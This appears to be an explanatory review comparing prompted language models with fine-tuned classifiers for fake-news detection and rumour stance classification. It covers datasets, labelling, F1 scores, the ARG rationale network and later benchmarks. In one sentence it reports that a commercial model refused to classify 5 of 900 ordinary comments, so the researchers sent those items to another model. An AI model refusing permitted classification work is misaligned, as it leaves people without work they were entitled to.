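# Detecting fake news and rumour stance with language models: prompting compared with fine-tuned classifiers

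## The two tasks and the two ways of building a classifier

Fake-news detection means automatically classifying a news item or claim, usually as real or fake. Rumour stance classification is a related task that determines whether a reply to a rumour supports it, disputes it, asks for evidence or comments without doing any of these. Journalists and emergency services can use both, since false stories spread faster than people can check them.

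Most current systems for either task start from a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text. There are two main ways to turn such a model into a classifier. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples that people have labelled. Prompting means writing an instruction in ordinary words and taking the model's answer as the label, with no further training. Labelled examples are slow and expensive to make, so prompting is appealing if it works as well. Researchers have compared the two many times and their results conflict, partly because of how people made the labels and which scores they reported.

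### One story, two tasks

In an invented example, a website runs an article about the town of Ardmouth under the headline "Ardmouth council admits chemical spill in reservoir". There was no spill, and the council admitted nothing. A fake-news detector given the headline, with or without the article, should output "fake".

A few hours earlier, before anyone had tested the water, a resident posted that the reservoir was contaminated and the council was hiding it. At that point, the post was a rumour, which *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) defines as a "circulating story of questionable veracity" that seems credible but is hard to verify. The paper describes RumourEval, a public competition on Twitter rumours that used four stance labels: support, deny, query and comment (SDQC). Replies to the Ardmouth post might look like this.

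| Reply | Stance |
|---|---|
| "It's true, my sister works at the plant and they've shut the intake." | support |
| "No they haven't. I drove past an hour ago and it's running." | deny |
| "Who told you this? Is there an official notice?" | query |
| "This council can't even fix the potholes." | comment |

These labels would stay the same whatever the laboratory later found in the water. The first reply supports the rumour even if the sister is mistaken. A pattern of denials and queries may help someone judge whether a rumour is true, as Derczynski and colleagues intended, but that judgement requires a further inference.

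A reply's stance is also its position on the rumour, not on the post directly above it. If a fifth person answers the denial with "Exactly, people will believe anything", that reply agrees with the post above it but denies the rumour, so its label is deny. In the PHEME collection of Twitter threads, however, annotators marked whether each reply agreed with the thread's opening post. *Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task Exploiting the Tree Structure* (2016) describes converting these labels into stance towards the rumour, which changes the label whenever the opening post is a denial.

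Some researchers use coarser categories. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, sorted 900 Reddit comments about three debunked claims into belief, fact-check and other. Belief corresponds to support, fact-check corresponds to deny, and "other" covers both queries and comments.

### Where the labels come from

Before anyone can train or score a classifier, someone has to decide the correct label for each item. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) sort datasets by whether experts judged single claims, whole articles or publishers.

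Claim labels usually come from professional fact-checkers. The American outlet PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire, and the widely used LIAR dataset contains about 12,800 short statements with these ratings. Most experiments need two labels, and researchers merge the six in different ways. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, counted the top two ratings as true and the bottom two as false, and dropped "barely true" and "half-true", which left about 8,000 statements. Other researchers split the scale in the middle and keep every statement. Two papers that report scores on "binary LIAR" may therefore have used different tests, and the version without the middle ratings is probably easier.

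Fact-checkers also spend most of their time on falsehoods, which leaves a dataset short of true items. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) met this problem when they built *FakeNewsNet* using GossipCop, a site that scores celebrity stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of its stories scored below 5. The researchers used those as the fake items and collected the real ones from the entertainment site E! Online, counting every article there as true. The celebrity stories in the dataset are therefore labelled fake based on their individual scores, but real based on the outlet's reputation.

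Some datasets label articles solely by their publisher's reputation. *NELA-GT-2022* (2022), a collection of news articles, groups publishers as reliable, mixed or unreliable using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate publishers. Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, count about 1.78 million articles from 361 outlets in the collection. This method is attractive because a few hundred publisher ratings are enough to label every article.

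But such a label is a weak proxy for truth. Unreliable publishers print plenty of accurate stories, sometimes to look more trustworthy, and reliable ones make mistakes. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from their own publisher-labelled collection and judged each in isolation. They found 30 that probably or almost certainly lacked credibility, and all but four of those came from publishers in the "questionable" or "conspiracy" classes, so the label does carry information. But the other 127 articles passed, and because the sample was spread across the classes of publisher, many of those very probably came from outlets with a bad rating.

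A model trained on publisher labels can also learn to recognise the publisher. In the ISOT dataset, every real article comes from Reuters and the fake ones come from various flagged websites. Iceland trained several models on the ISOT headlines alone, and four of them reached 99.9% accuracy. Headlines don't contain enough information to check the news that accurately, so the obvious explanation is that the models recognised Reuters headlines. Researchers call this kind of feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with truth. Dataset builders can reduce the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves, then trained a model to name the publisher from the text, and it mostly failed except on the most prolific outlets.

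Stance labels can't be taken from existing verdicts, so people assign them by reading the replies. In RumourEval, journalists picked out the rumours and crowd workers labelled the posts, agreeing on 81.1% of opening posts but only 62.2% of replies. Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed more often, 83.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.752, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance. About 78% of their disagreements involved the "other" category. Because trained readers differ this often, a classifier that matches every label has learned something besides stance.

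Language models now make labels too. Raza and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label 10,000 political news articles as real or fake, and eight reviewers then checked the labels. RoBERTa, a widely used language model, reached an F1 score (a measure defined below) of 89.7% when trained and tested on these labels, against 83.6% on a sample of NELA-GT-2022. Raza and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 labels are more accurate. The gap could equally arise because GPT-4 worked from the title and text, so its labels follow features of the text and are easier for another model reading the same text to reproduce.

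Even when a claim is labelled correctly, its text can contain too little information for a classifier to determine the label. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts examined claims from 29 datasets, and each found at least half the claims impossible to judge without searching for evidence. The paper's example is a claim about what "the senator" said that doesn't identify the senator. A model that does well on such claims from the text alone is relying on some regularity in the dataset.

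### Fine-tuning, step by step

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. It is 512 for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and many times larger for recent commercial models. News articles often exceed 512 tokens, so researchers using BERT have to cut them, and the effects depend on where they cut. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025), articles in the Spanish dataset average 607 tokens in the training part and 843 in the test part, while FakeNewsNet items average 17, the length of a headline.

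BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. An encoder processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each token depends on the words on both sides. A decoder, such as GPT or Llama, generates text one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. Fine-tuning usually starts from an encoder already trained on general text, mostly by predicting hidden words.

The developer feeds in the Ardmouth headline and the encoder turns it into a list of numbers, **h**; in the basic BERT there are 768 of them. On top of the encoder the developer adds a small new layer, the classification head, with its own weights **w** and a constant *b*. Raza and colleagues write the result as

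p(fake) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the sum in brackets comes to 1.2, then p(fake) is about 0.77, and with the usual threshold of 0.5 the output is "fake". At first the head's weights are random and its answers are worthless. Training runs through the labelled examples, compares each probability with the label, and shifts the weights of the head and the encoder slightly so as to reduce the error. Lee and colleagues went through their data up to ten times and stopped early if the score on a held-out 15% of the training comments failed to improve for two rounds.

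For stance, the head has four outputs instead of one, and the softmax function turns them into four probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier always returns a valid label, but its set of labels is fixed. A classifier trained on real and fake cannot return "unverified", and adding that category requires new examples and retraining.

Decoders can also be fine-tuned. Raza and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on prompts paired with correct answers, then ran each trained model on every test article five times and took the majority label. So the choice between encoder and decoder is separate from the choice between fine-tuning and prompting. An experiment that compares a fine-tuned BERT with a prompted GPT changes both at once, and cannot by itself show which change made the difference.

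### Prompting, step by step

Maggini and colleagues build their prompts in a fixed order: a role for the model, the task, definitions or instructions, the text to classify, and the form the answer should take. A short prompt on that pattern, for the Ardmouth headline, would be:

> You check stories for a regional newspaper. Decide whether the news item below is real or fake. It is real if its main factual claim is true and fake if that claim is untrue.
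>
> News item: Ardmouth council admits chemical spill in reservoir
>
> Answer with one word, real or fake.

This prompt is zero-shot because it contains no labelled examples. Adding a few labelled items before the headline makes it few-shot. The developer can also expand the definitions into a codebook with criteria and borderline cases, like those human annotators use. Maggini and colleagues wrote theirs with a political scientist. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. The order matters because a decoder generates text from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the label can't affect it.

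The model's output is free text, so a program has to turn it into a label. Lee and colleagues looked first for an exact match with one of the permitted labels, then for a label anywhere in the answer, and repeated the request if both failed. One commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to classify 5 of the 900 comments, so they sent those to an older version. Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. Both policies are defensible, but a model that often ignores the requested format will score lower under the stricter one, regardless of how well it detects fake news.

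Prompting sometimes relies on labelled data too. Maggini and colleagues tried various prompt wordings and kept those that did best on the training set. This is sensible, but it means that even their zero-shot results drew on labelled examples.

### Scores

A confusion matrix counts each combination of predicted and true label. Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 articles, of which 20 are fake.

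| | Truly fake | Truly real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as fake | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Classified as real | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (12 + 76) / 100 = 0.88. Precision for a class is the share of items given that label that belong to the class, which for fake is 12/16 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the class that the classifier found, which for fake is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which for fake is 0.667. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. For the real class, precision is 76/84 = 0.905, recall is 76/80 = 0.95 and F1 is 0.927.

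Macro-F1 averages the class scores with equal weight: (0.667 + 0.927) / 2 = 0.797. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size: 0.2 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.927 = 0.875. The same classifier therefore scores 0.80 or 0.88, depending on which average is reported.

The gap between weighted F1 and macro-F1 widens as classifiers get worse. A program that called all 100 articles real would have an accuracy of 0.80 and a weighted F1 of 0.71, but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because its F1 for fake is zero. RumourEval had a similar problem, since most replies were comments and the organisers ranked systems by accuracy. Answering "comment" every time scored 0.741, better than four of the eight competing systems, but its macro-F1 over the four labels works out at about 0.21. When the rare class is the one that matters, macro-F1 is less misleading than weighted F1. Some stance researchers go further and use wF2,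 a weighted score that favours the rarer, more informative labels.

Papers use the name "macro F1" for more than one formula. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that some researchers compute it as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On the matrix above, that gives 0.800 instead of 0.797, but on other data the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Of the 42 papers describing competitions that Opitz examined, fewer than a quarter gave a formula. He also notes that precision, unlike recall, does not carry over to data with a different mix of classes, which becomes important when fake items are scarce, as they are in most real streams of posts.

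### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both kinds of classifier should be tested on the same items. Lee and colleagues divided their 900 comments into five parts, trained the encoders on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating the parts so that every comment was tested once. They scored the prompted models on the same five parts. Since each model classified every comment, they could test whether a difference in score was larger than expected by chance.

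Using the same labels for both methods takes care because a label's name may not convey everything it covers. One of the claims Lee and colleagues studied was that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, and their annotation guide lists outrage and anti-billionaire sentiment under "belief". A fine-tuned model can learn that convention from examples, but a prompted model cannot if its instructions contain only the phrase "spreads misinformation". Some of the advantage of fine-tuning therefore comes from learning the annotation rules, which is useful to someone who wants those rules applied but misleading to someone who wants to find people who believe the claim.

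Every result should be reported with the amount of training data used. Maggini and colleagues fine-tuned on 676 articles for Spanish and 18,556 items for FakeNewsNet, while Raza and colleagues used about 8,000 articles. A finding that fine-tuning beats prompting with 18,556 training examples is little help to a newsroom that has labelled 200.

The test items should also be new to the model, which is hard to ensure with large prompted models because their training text may include the items or later fact-checks of them, a problem called contamination. Background knowledge about sources also complicates the comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two recent models and found that it often referred to publishers whose reputations the models had learned in training. A small classifier that judges the article's wording lacks this advantage.

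## GPT-3.5 against a fine-tuned BERT on Chinese and English news

*Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023; presented at AAAI 2024) compared GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with a fine-tuned BERT on Chinese and English news. BERT did better in both languages. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of news but wrote analyses good enough to help a smaller model, and they built a system that used them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later researchers have run newer models on the same test items, so the BERT scores are still a useful baseline.

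### Datasets, prompts and scores

The Chinese items come from Weibo21, a collection of posts from the social network Weibo, and the English ones from GossipCop, the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and split both datasets by date, so that BERT trained on older stories and was tested on newer ones. This left 5,204 training and 1,951 test items in Chinese, and 3,884 and 1,258 in English, plus a validation set for each. Fake items make up 55% of the Chinese training set and 42% of the Chinese test set, compared with 26% and 19% in English.

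The researchers tested GPT-3.5 with four kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained a task description and the news item, and sometimes assigned the model a role, partly to reduce refusals. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt added a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". The few-shot prompt included four labelled items, two real and two fake, a number the researchers chose after trying two, four and eight. The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt added reasoning to each example, taken from GPT-3.5's earlier answers that were correct and sensible. BERT processed at most 170 tokens of each item.

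The scores below are macro-F1, and a point is 0.01.

| Method | Chinese | Points behind BERT | English | Points behind BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 7.7 | 0.568 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 0.677 | 7.6 | 0.666 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.725 | 2.8 | 0.697 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot chain-of-thought | 0.681 | 7.2 | 0.702 | 6.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | | 0.765 | |

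Adding four examples to the prompt improved the score in every case. Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the score a lot with the English zero-shot prompt, but lowered it by more than four points with the Chinese few-shot prompt.

Based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, GPT-3.5 with its best prompt caught about 127 of the 234 fake items in the English test and wrongly flagged about 128 real ones, while BERT caught about 139 and wrongly flagged about 78. Most of BERT's advantage on this test therefore came from fewer false alarms. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.813, while labelling every item real would have scored 0.814.

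The pattern reverses on the Chinese test. BERT caught about 670 of the 814 fakes and GPT-3.5 about 540, but BERT also mislabelled more real items as fake, about 340 compared with 245. BERT labelled 52% of the test items fake, close to the 55% that were fake in its training data and well above the 42% that were fake in the test. It may therefore have caught some of the extra fakes because it had learned that fakes are common.

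### The reasons GPT-3.5 gave

The researchers then examined the reasoning GPT-3.5 gave in response to the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. They sorted its answers for 500 items from each dataset by hand, according to the kind of argument used. An answer could contain several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of argument | Share of Chinese answers | Macro-F1 | Share of English answers | Macro-F1 |
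|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual description (tone, wording) | 65% | 0.706 | 71% | 0.653 |
| Common sense | 71% | 0.698 | 60% | 0.680 |
| Factuality | 17% | 0.629 | 24% | 0.626 |
| Other | 4% | 0.649 | 8% | 0.704 |

One post warned everybody to stop buying cherries because nearly all of that year's crop had maggots. GPT-3.5 correctly classified it as fake, citing an urgent tone that seemed designed to spread panic. Another post accused a local official of having nine properties and six wives, and GPT-3.5 correctly rejected it as wildly implausible.

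GPT-3.5 was less reliable when it appealed to facts. One post claimed that a Communist Party congress had lowered the marriage age to 18. GPT-3.5 labelled it "real" because Chinese law supposedly already allowed marriage at 18, but the minimum age is 22 for men and 20 for women. Hu and colleagues attributed such errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently, and left factual arguments out of their later experiments.

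Next they told GPT-3.5 to reason from a single perspective and ran it on the full test sets. Using only common sense, it scored 0.678 in Chinese, the same as with free reasoning, and 0.698 in English, three points better than with free reasoning. Using only tone and wording, it scored 0.667 in Chinese and 0.611 in English. A model that does as well or better when it considers less is probably combining its reasons badly. This is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that GPT-3.5 could not select and integrate reasons, though the evidence is clear only in English.

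The paper also reports two ways of combining BERT's verdict with GPT-3.5's verdicts based on common sense and on wording. A majority vote scored 0.735 in Chinese and 0.724 in English, both below BERT alone. An "oracle" vote, which counts an item as correct if any of the three verdicts was right, scored 0.908 and 0.878. Hu and colleagues took the oracle scores to indicate how much a good combination could gain.

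The oracle scores are weaker evidence than they look, because an oracle counts an item as correct if any verdict is right, even by chance. If two coin tosses replaced the two GPT-3.5 verdicts, both would be wrong a quarter of the time, so the oracle would correct three-quarters of BERT's errors and score about 0.94 on either dataset.

### Other explanations for the gap

The training cut-off, the date of the latest text a model was trained on, does not explain the result. GPT-3.5's training text ran to September 2021, and the stories in both datasets are older than that. BERT's general training text ended earlier, so unfamiliar events should have hurt BERT's performance more.

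A simpler explanation is that BERT had thousands of labelled examples and GPT-3.5 had four at most. Hu and colleagues mention this when they discuss the scores. In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025), fine-tuned BERT-type models also did much better than prompted open models, and the researchers attributed this to the prompted models' lack of task-specific training. That is surely part of the answer, but it is unclear whether the training teaches models something about truth or shortcuts based on writing style and subject matter.

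In *FactGuard*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model reduce each article to its topic and main content, then trained a small classifier on these extracts alone. On Weibo21 the score fell from 0.768 with the full text to 0.690, within the range of scores from GPT-3.5's prompts. On GossipCop it was 0.765 with the full text and 0.769 with the extracts. Much of the Chinese classifier's lead over GPT-3.5 therefore seems to come from wording, although the extracts may also have lost factual detail, and He and colleagues used a different extraction model for each language.

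The English result suggests that subject matter helps distinguish real stories from fake ones. GossipCop's real items all come from E! Online, so a classifier can do better by learning which kinds of story that site covers.

In *RoE-FND*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested more directly the idea that models fail at choosing between reasons. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, evidence along with each claim. To prepare, the model analysed labelled items twice, once without seeing the correct label and once with it. When the analysis without the label was wrong, the model compared the two and recorded the mistake as a lesson. To judge a new claim, it wrote one analysis and a second arguing for the opposite verdict, looked up the lesson from the most similar past case and picked the better analysis.

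Accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.891 on CHEF, a Chinese dataset, and from 0.745 to 0.860 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Lessons collected on PolitiFact claims worked almost as well on Snopes (0.843), so they were not specific to one dataset. These results are good evidence that a model can write a sound analysis and still fail to choose it. But the lessons came from thousands of labelled items, so the method is also a kind of task-specific training. With the same procedure, GPT-3.5 reached only 0.643 on CHEF.

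### Newer models on the same two datasets

So far, stronger models have closed the gap with the fine-tuned BERT only in Chinese, not in English, which suggests that GPT-3.5's weak reasoning doesn't fully explain the gap.

He and colleagues report scores of 0.725 on Weibo21 and 0.691 on GossipCop for GPT-4o mini, about the same as GPT-3.5 with its best prompts. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) tested DeepSeek V3, a much larger Chinese model. Their scores for Hu and colleagues' system almost match the original ones, so they very probably used the same test items.

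*MANTIS* (2026) evaluates the newest model. Its test sets contain equal numbers of real and fake items, with 1,584 items from GossipCop and 1,350 from Weibo21. Its prompt asks for a one-word answer with no reasoning.

| Model | Source | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Hu and colleagues | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | Hu and colleagues | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o mini | He and colleagues | 0.725 | 0.691 |
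| DeepSeek V3 | Tian and colleagues | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | *MANTIS* | not run | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *MANTIS* | 0.769 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | *MANTIS* | not run | 0.535 |

On Weibo21, prompted models now match or slightly outperform BERT, even one as small as Qwen2.5-7B. Contamination may explain some of this, since Weibo21 has been public for years and Qwen's developers train on a great deal of Chinese text. On GossipCop, every prompted model does much worse than BERT, and the larger and newer ones mostly do worse than GPT-3.5.

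By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek V3 labelled only about 52 of the 1,258 English items fake. It was right about nearly all of them but missed about 185 of the 234 fakes. One fake story, reprinted by Tian and colleagues, says a trip to Paris might end Kim Kardashian's marriage and cites an unnamed source on her emotions. Nothing in it is impossible, so "real" is a reasonable guess without further information, but a classifier trained on GossipCop has seen many such stories labelled "fake".

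Prompted models do much better where the fake items make claims that are easier to assess from general knowledge. In *MANTIS*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.804 on political news from PolitiFact and BERT scored 0.866, though that test has only 90 articles. The large gap on GossipCop therefore probably has more to do with that dataset than with prompting in general.

Reasoning models might also change the result. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-5.1 detected between 67% and 73% of the fake stories that a language model had written from a direct request, and GPT-4o detected about 10%. These rates cover only fake stories, so GPT-5.1's would also be higher if it labelled more news as fake, whether or not it was. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest model in the table, answered without reasoning first.

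### A small network that weighs the reasons

Hu and colleagues' solution was to have GPT-3.5 write the analyses and use a small trained network to classify the news as real or fake. They called the network the adaptive rationale guidance network (ARG), where a rationale is a written reason.

GPT-3.5 receives the Ardmouth headline, "Ardmouth council admits chemical spill in reservoir", twice, once with an instruction to reason from the wording and once with an instruction to reason from common sense. In the first analysis, it might describe the headline as plain and unemotional and lean towards real. In the second, it might reason that a council admitting a spill would also have told people to stop drinking the water, and lean towards fake. ARG takes in the headline and both analyses and outputs one verdict.

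Two BERT models turn the texts into numbers, one for the news and one for the analyses. The result is a matrix for each text, **X** for the news, **R**ₜ for the wording analysis and **R**꜀ for the common-sense analysis, with a row for every token. Cross-attention then relates the news to each analysis. For every token of one text, it computes a weighted average over the tokens of the other, with the largest weights on the tokens that match best:

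CA(**Q**, **K**, **V**) = softmax(**Q**′ · **K**′ / √d) **V**′

Here **Q**′, **K**′ and **V**′ are the input matrices after multiplication by learned weights, and d is the length of a row. The network applies this operation in both directions and averages the results over the tokens. For the wording analysis, this gives one vector, **f**ₜ→ₓ, that represents the news weighted by its relevance to the analysis, and another, **f**ₓ→ₜ, that represents the analysis weighted by its relevance to the news.

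Two extra training tasks teach the network to handle the analyses. In one, it predicts from the analysis alone which verdict GPT-3.5 reached, so that it learns which verdict an argument supports. In the other, it predicts from **f**ₓ→ₜ whether that verdict was correct, which is known for the training items from their true labels.

The same vector also passes through a small layer that outputs a weight, wₜ, and the network multiplies **f**ₜ→ₓ by it. An analysis that looks unhelpful for a particular item should get a low weight. The common-sense analysis goes through the same steps. Finally the network adds up the news vector and the two weighted vectors, using three further learned weights between 0 and 1, and a classification head turns the sum into a verdict. The training loss is

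L = L_verdict + β₁(L_usefulness) + β₂(L_GPT-verdict)

where each of the last two terms covers both analyses, and the researchers tuned β₁ and β₂ by trying a range of values.

ARG still needs two GPT-3.5 analyses for every item it judges. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues trained a second network, ARG-D, by distillation, training one model to imitate another. ARG-D starts with ARG's news encoder and classification head. A new module replaces the analyses and learns to produce, from the news alone, a vector as close as possible to the combined vector inside ARG. The loss adds the mean squared difference between those two vectors to the usual error on the label. Once trained, ARG-D takes the same input as an ordinary BERT classifier and makes no calls to a language model.

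### What the adviser adds

The scores, again in macro-F1, show where the improvement comes from.

| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with the analyses simply appended to its features | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG without either extra training task | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| ARG without the usefulness task | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| ARG-D, no language model at use | 0.771 | 0.778 |

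ARG beat BERT by 3.1 points in Chinese and 2.5 in English. It classified about 60 more of the 1,951 Chinese items correctly, and about 20 more of the 1,258 English items. Nearly half of the gain came from giving BERT the analyses. The usefulness task, which most directly addresses the problem of choosing between reasons, added 0.3 points in Chinese and 0.8 in English.

Differences that small are hard to tell from chance. In *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), BERT averaged 0.788 on GossipCop, only 0.2 points below ARG's score, and its score varied by about 0.7 points between training runs. The set-ups may differ, but a change of set-up evidently changes BERT's score nearly as much as the adviser does. ARG's overall gain is probably real, since it appears in both languages, but the table does not show that the network learned which reasons to trust.

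There is some further evidence that the analyses matter, since ARG's corrections of BERT seem to follow them more often than chance would produce. GPT-3.5 had been right from at least one perspective on 79.6% of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong. By the oracle score, at least one perspective was right on only about 63% of BERT's Chinese errors. The reverse arrangement, with BERT's verdict and confidence added to GPT-3.5's prompt, worked less well. It scored 0.757 in Chinese and 0.736 in English, and the English score is below that of BERT alone.

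ARG-D kept more than half of the gain in both languages. Hu and colleagues also ran ARG-D on every item and sent only its least confident cases to ARG. With 23% of the items passed on, the combination matched ARG's score of 0.784 in Chinese.

Later designs have scored slightly higher. In one, He and colleagues reused the common-sense analyses from the 2023 study, added their own extracts of topic and content, and reached 0.801 in Chinese and 0.805 in English, or 0.788 and 0.790 after distillation. They also criticised ARG's usefulness task because nobody knows at the time of use whether the language model's verdict is correct, so the network has to predict this.

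Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, used a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 for every feature of every token, to control how much GPT-4o's explanations affect the result. On a balanced GossipCop test, their system got 76.7% right, compared with 75.9% for SheepDog, a classifier trained on rewritten copies of the articles without LLM explanations, and 73.2% for ARG. ARG was at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues replaced its two analyses with a single general explanation. The gain over SheepDog was modest, at less than one point.

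All of these systems still need thousands of labelled articles, because the small network has to learn from examples just as BERT does. *Collaborative Evolution* (2025) criticises ARG and similar designs for this, and for generalising poorly to newly emerging events. A prompted model may be the only one of these options available to a newsroom facing a kind of story it has never labelled.

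## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on ten datasets in five languages

Hu and colleagues compared one prompted model with one fine-tuned encoder in two languages. In 2026, Maggini and colleagues published a much broader comparison of seven encoders and four decoders on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Three of the datasets contain real and fake news, and the other seven cover partisan slant, political leaning and harmful tweets. Fine-tuning outperformed prompting almost everywhere, and by a very large margin on fake news. Part of that margin is hard to believe, however, because some of the prompted models did far worse than random guessing.

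### The fake-news datasets

| Dataset | Language | Training items | Test items | Average tokens, training / test | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet | English | 18,556 | 4,640 | 17 / 16 | 26% |
| Spanish Fake News Corpus | Spanish | 676 | 572 | 607 / 843 | 50% |
| Fake.br | Brazilian Portuguese | 5,760 | 1,440 | 688 / 698 | 50% |

The FakeNewsNet items are short because they are headlines. Most are for celebrity stories from GossipCop, on which DeepSeek V3 and other prompted models scored well below a fine-tuned BERT. The Spanish and Portuguese datasets contain full articles. The Spanish articles come from newspapers, media companies' websites and fact-checking sites, and researchers collected and checked the Portuguese articles by hand.

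Maggini and colleagues report weighted F1. On this measure, a program that labelled every item real would score about 0.63 on the FakeNewsNet headlines and 0.33 on the two balanced datasets.

### Training the models

The encoders range from RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, to newer models such as ModernBERT, which can take in 8,192 tokens. XLM-RoBERTa, another encoder, was trained on text in 100 languages but can take in only 512 tokens. The decoders are Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama 3.1 8B in both a base version and an Instruct version trained to follow instructions. They have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them.

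Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. The training settings in the paper's appendix therefore include low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of them:

**W**′ = **W** + (α / r) **B** **A**

**W** is one of the model's weight matrices and stays frozen. **A** and **B** are thin matrices that at first have no effect and change during training. The rank r is the number of rows in **A** and columns in **B**, and α scales the correction. Maggini and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix that produces the attention queries is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. Its two thin matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many. The researchers applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices and went through the training data three times. They repeated every run five times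 and averaged the scores.

### Fine-tuned scores

The table leaves out POLITICS and mDeBERTa, two encoders that the researchers scored on FakeNewsNet only, and RoBERTa-base, which did slightly worse than RoBERTa-large.

| Model | Type | FakeNewsNet | Spanish | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.893 | not run | not run | |
| XLM-RoBERTa | encoder | 0.844 | 0.577 | 0.957 | 0.793 |
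| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.942 | 0.854 |
| ModernBERT-large | encoder | 0.846 | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder | 0.945 | 0.801 | 0.975 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | decoder | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.889 |
| Mistral Nemo | decoder | 0.855 | 0.722 | 0.976 | 0.851 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.974 | 0.835 |

Maggini and colleagues conclude that decoders detect fake news better than encoders, and they suggest that decoders do better on tasks that need knowledge of the world. They compare Llama's score of 0.907 with 0.854 for ModernBERT-base, which they call the best encoder. But ModernBERT-large did better, with three scores that average 0.883, not the 0.815 shown in the paper's table. The wrong figure matches the one in the next column, the model's score on Arabic tweets, so it is probably a copying mistake. With the correct average,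 the decoders' lead falls from 5.3 points to 2.4.

The remaining lead depends on a single score, the base Llama's 0.945 on FakeNewsNet. The Instruct version scored only 0.869 there, less than RoBERTa-large. Greater world knowledge can't explain the difference, because the Instruct version was built from the base model and shares its pretraining text. If the base model had also scored 0.869, its average would have been 0.882, level with ModernBERT-large. The published table doesn't include the spread between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether 0.945 is typical.

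On the Portuguese articles, all four decoders scored between 0.974 and 0.976, although their scores differed by up to 15 points in Spanish. This suggests the Portuguese fakes are easy to recognise. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, had already reached 89% accuracy on the Portuguese corpus Fake.br in 2018.

### Long articles and short windows

Since the average Spanish and Portuguese article is longer than 512 tokens, XLM-RoBERTa can't have received all of the text. The appendix lists neither a maximum input length nor a rule for cutting longer articles. Most software for these models keeps the beginning by default, so it probably cut the ends of the articles. The long-window models may not have received full articles either, because researchers often cap the length of training inputs to save memory.

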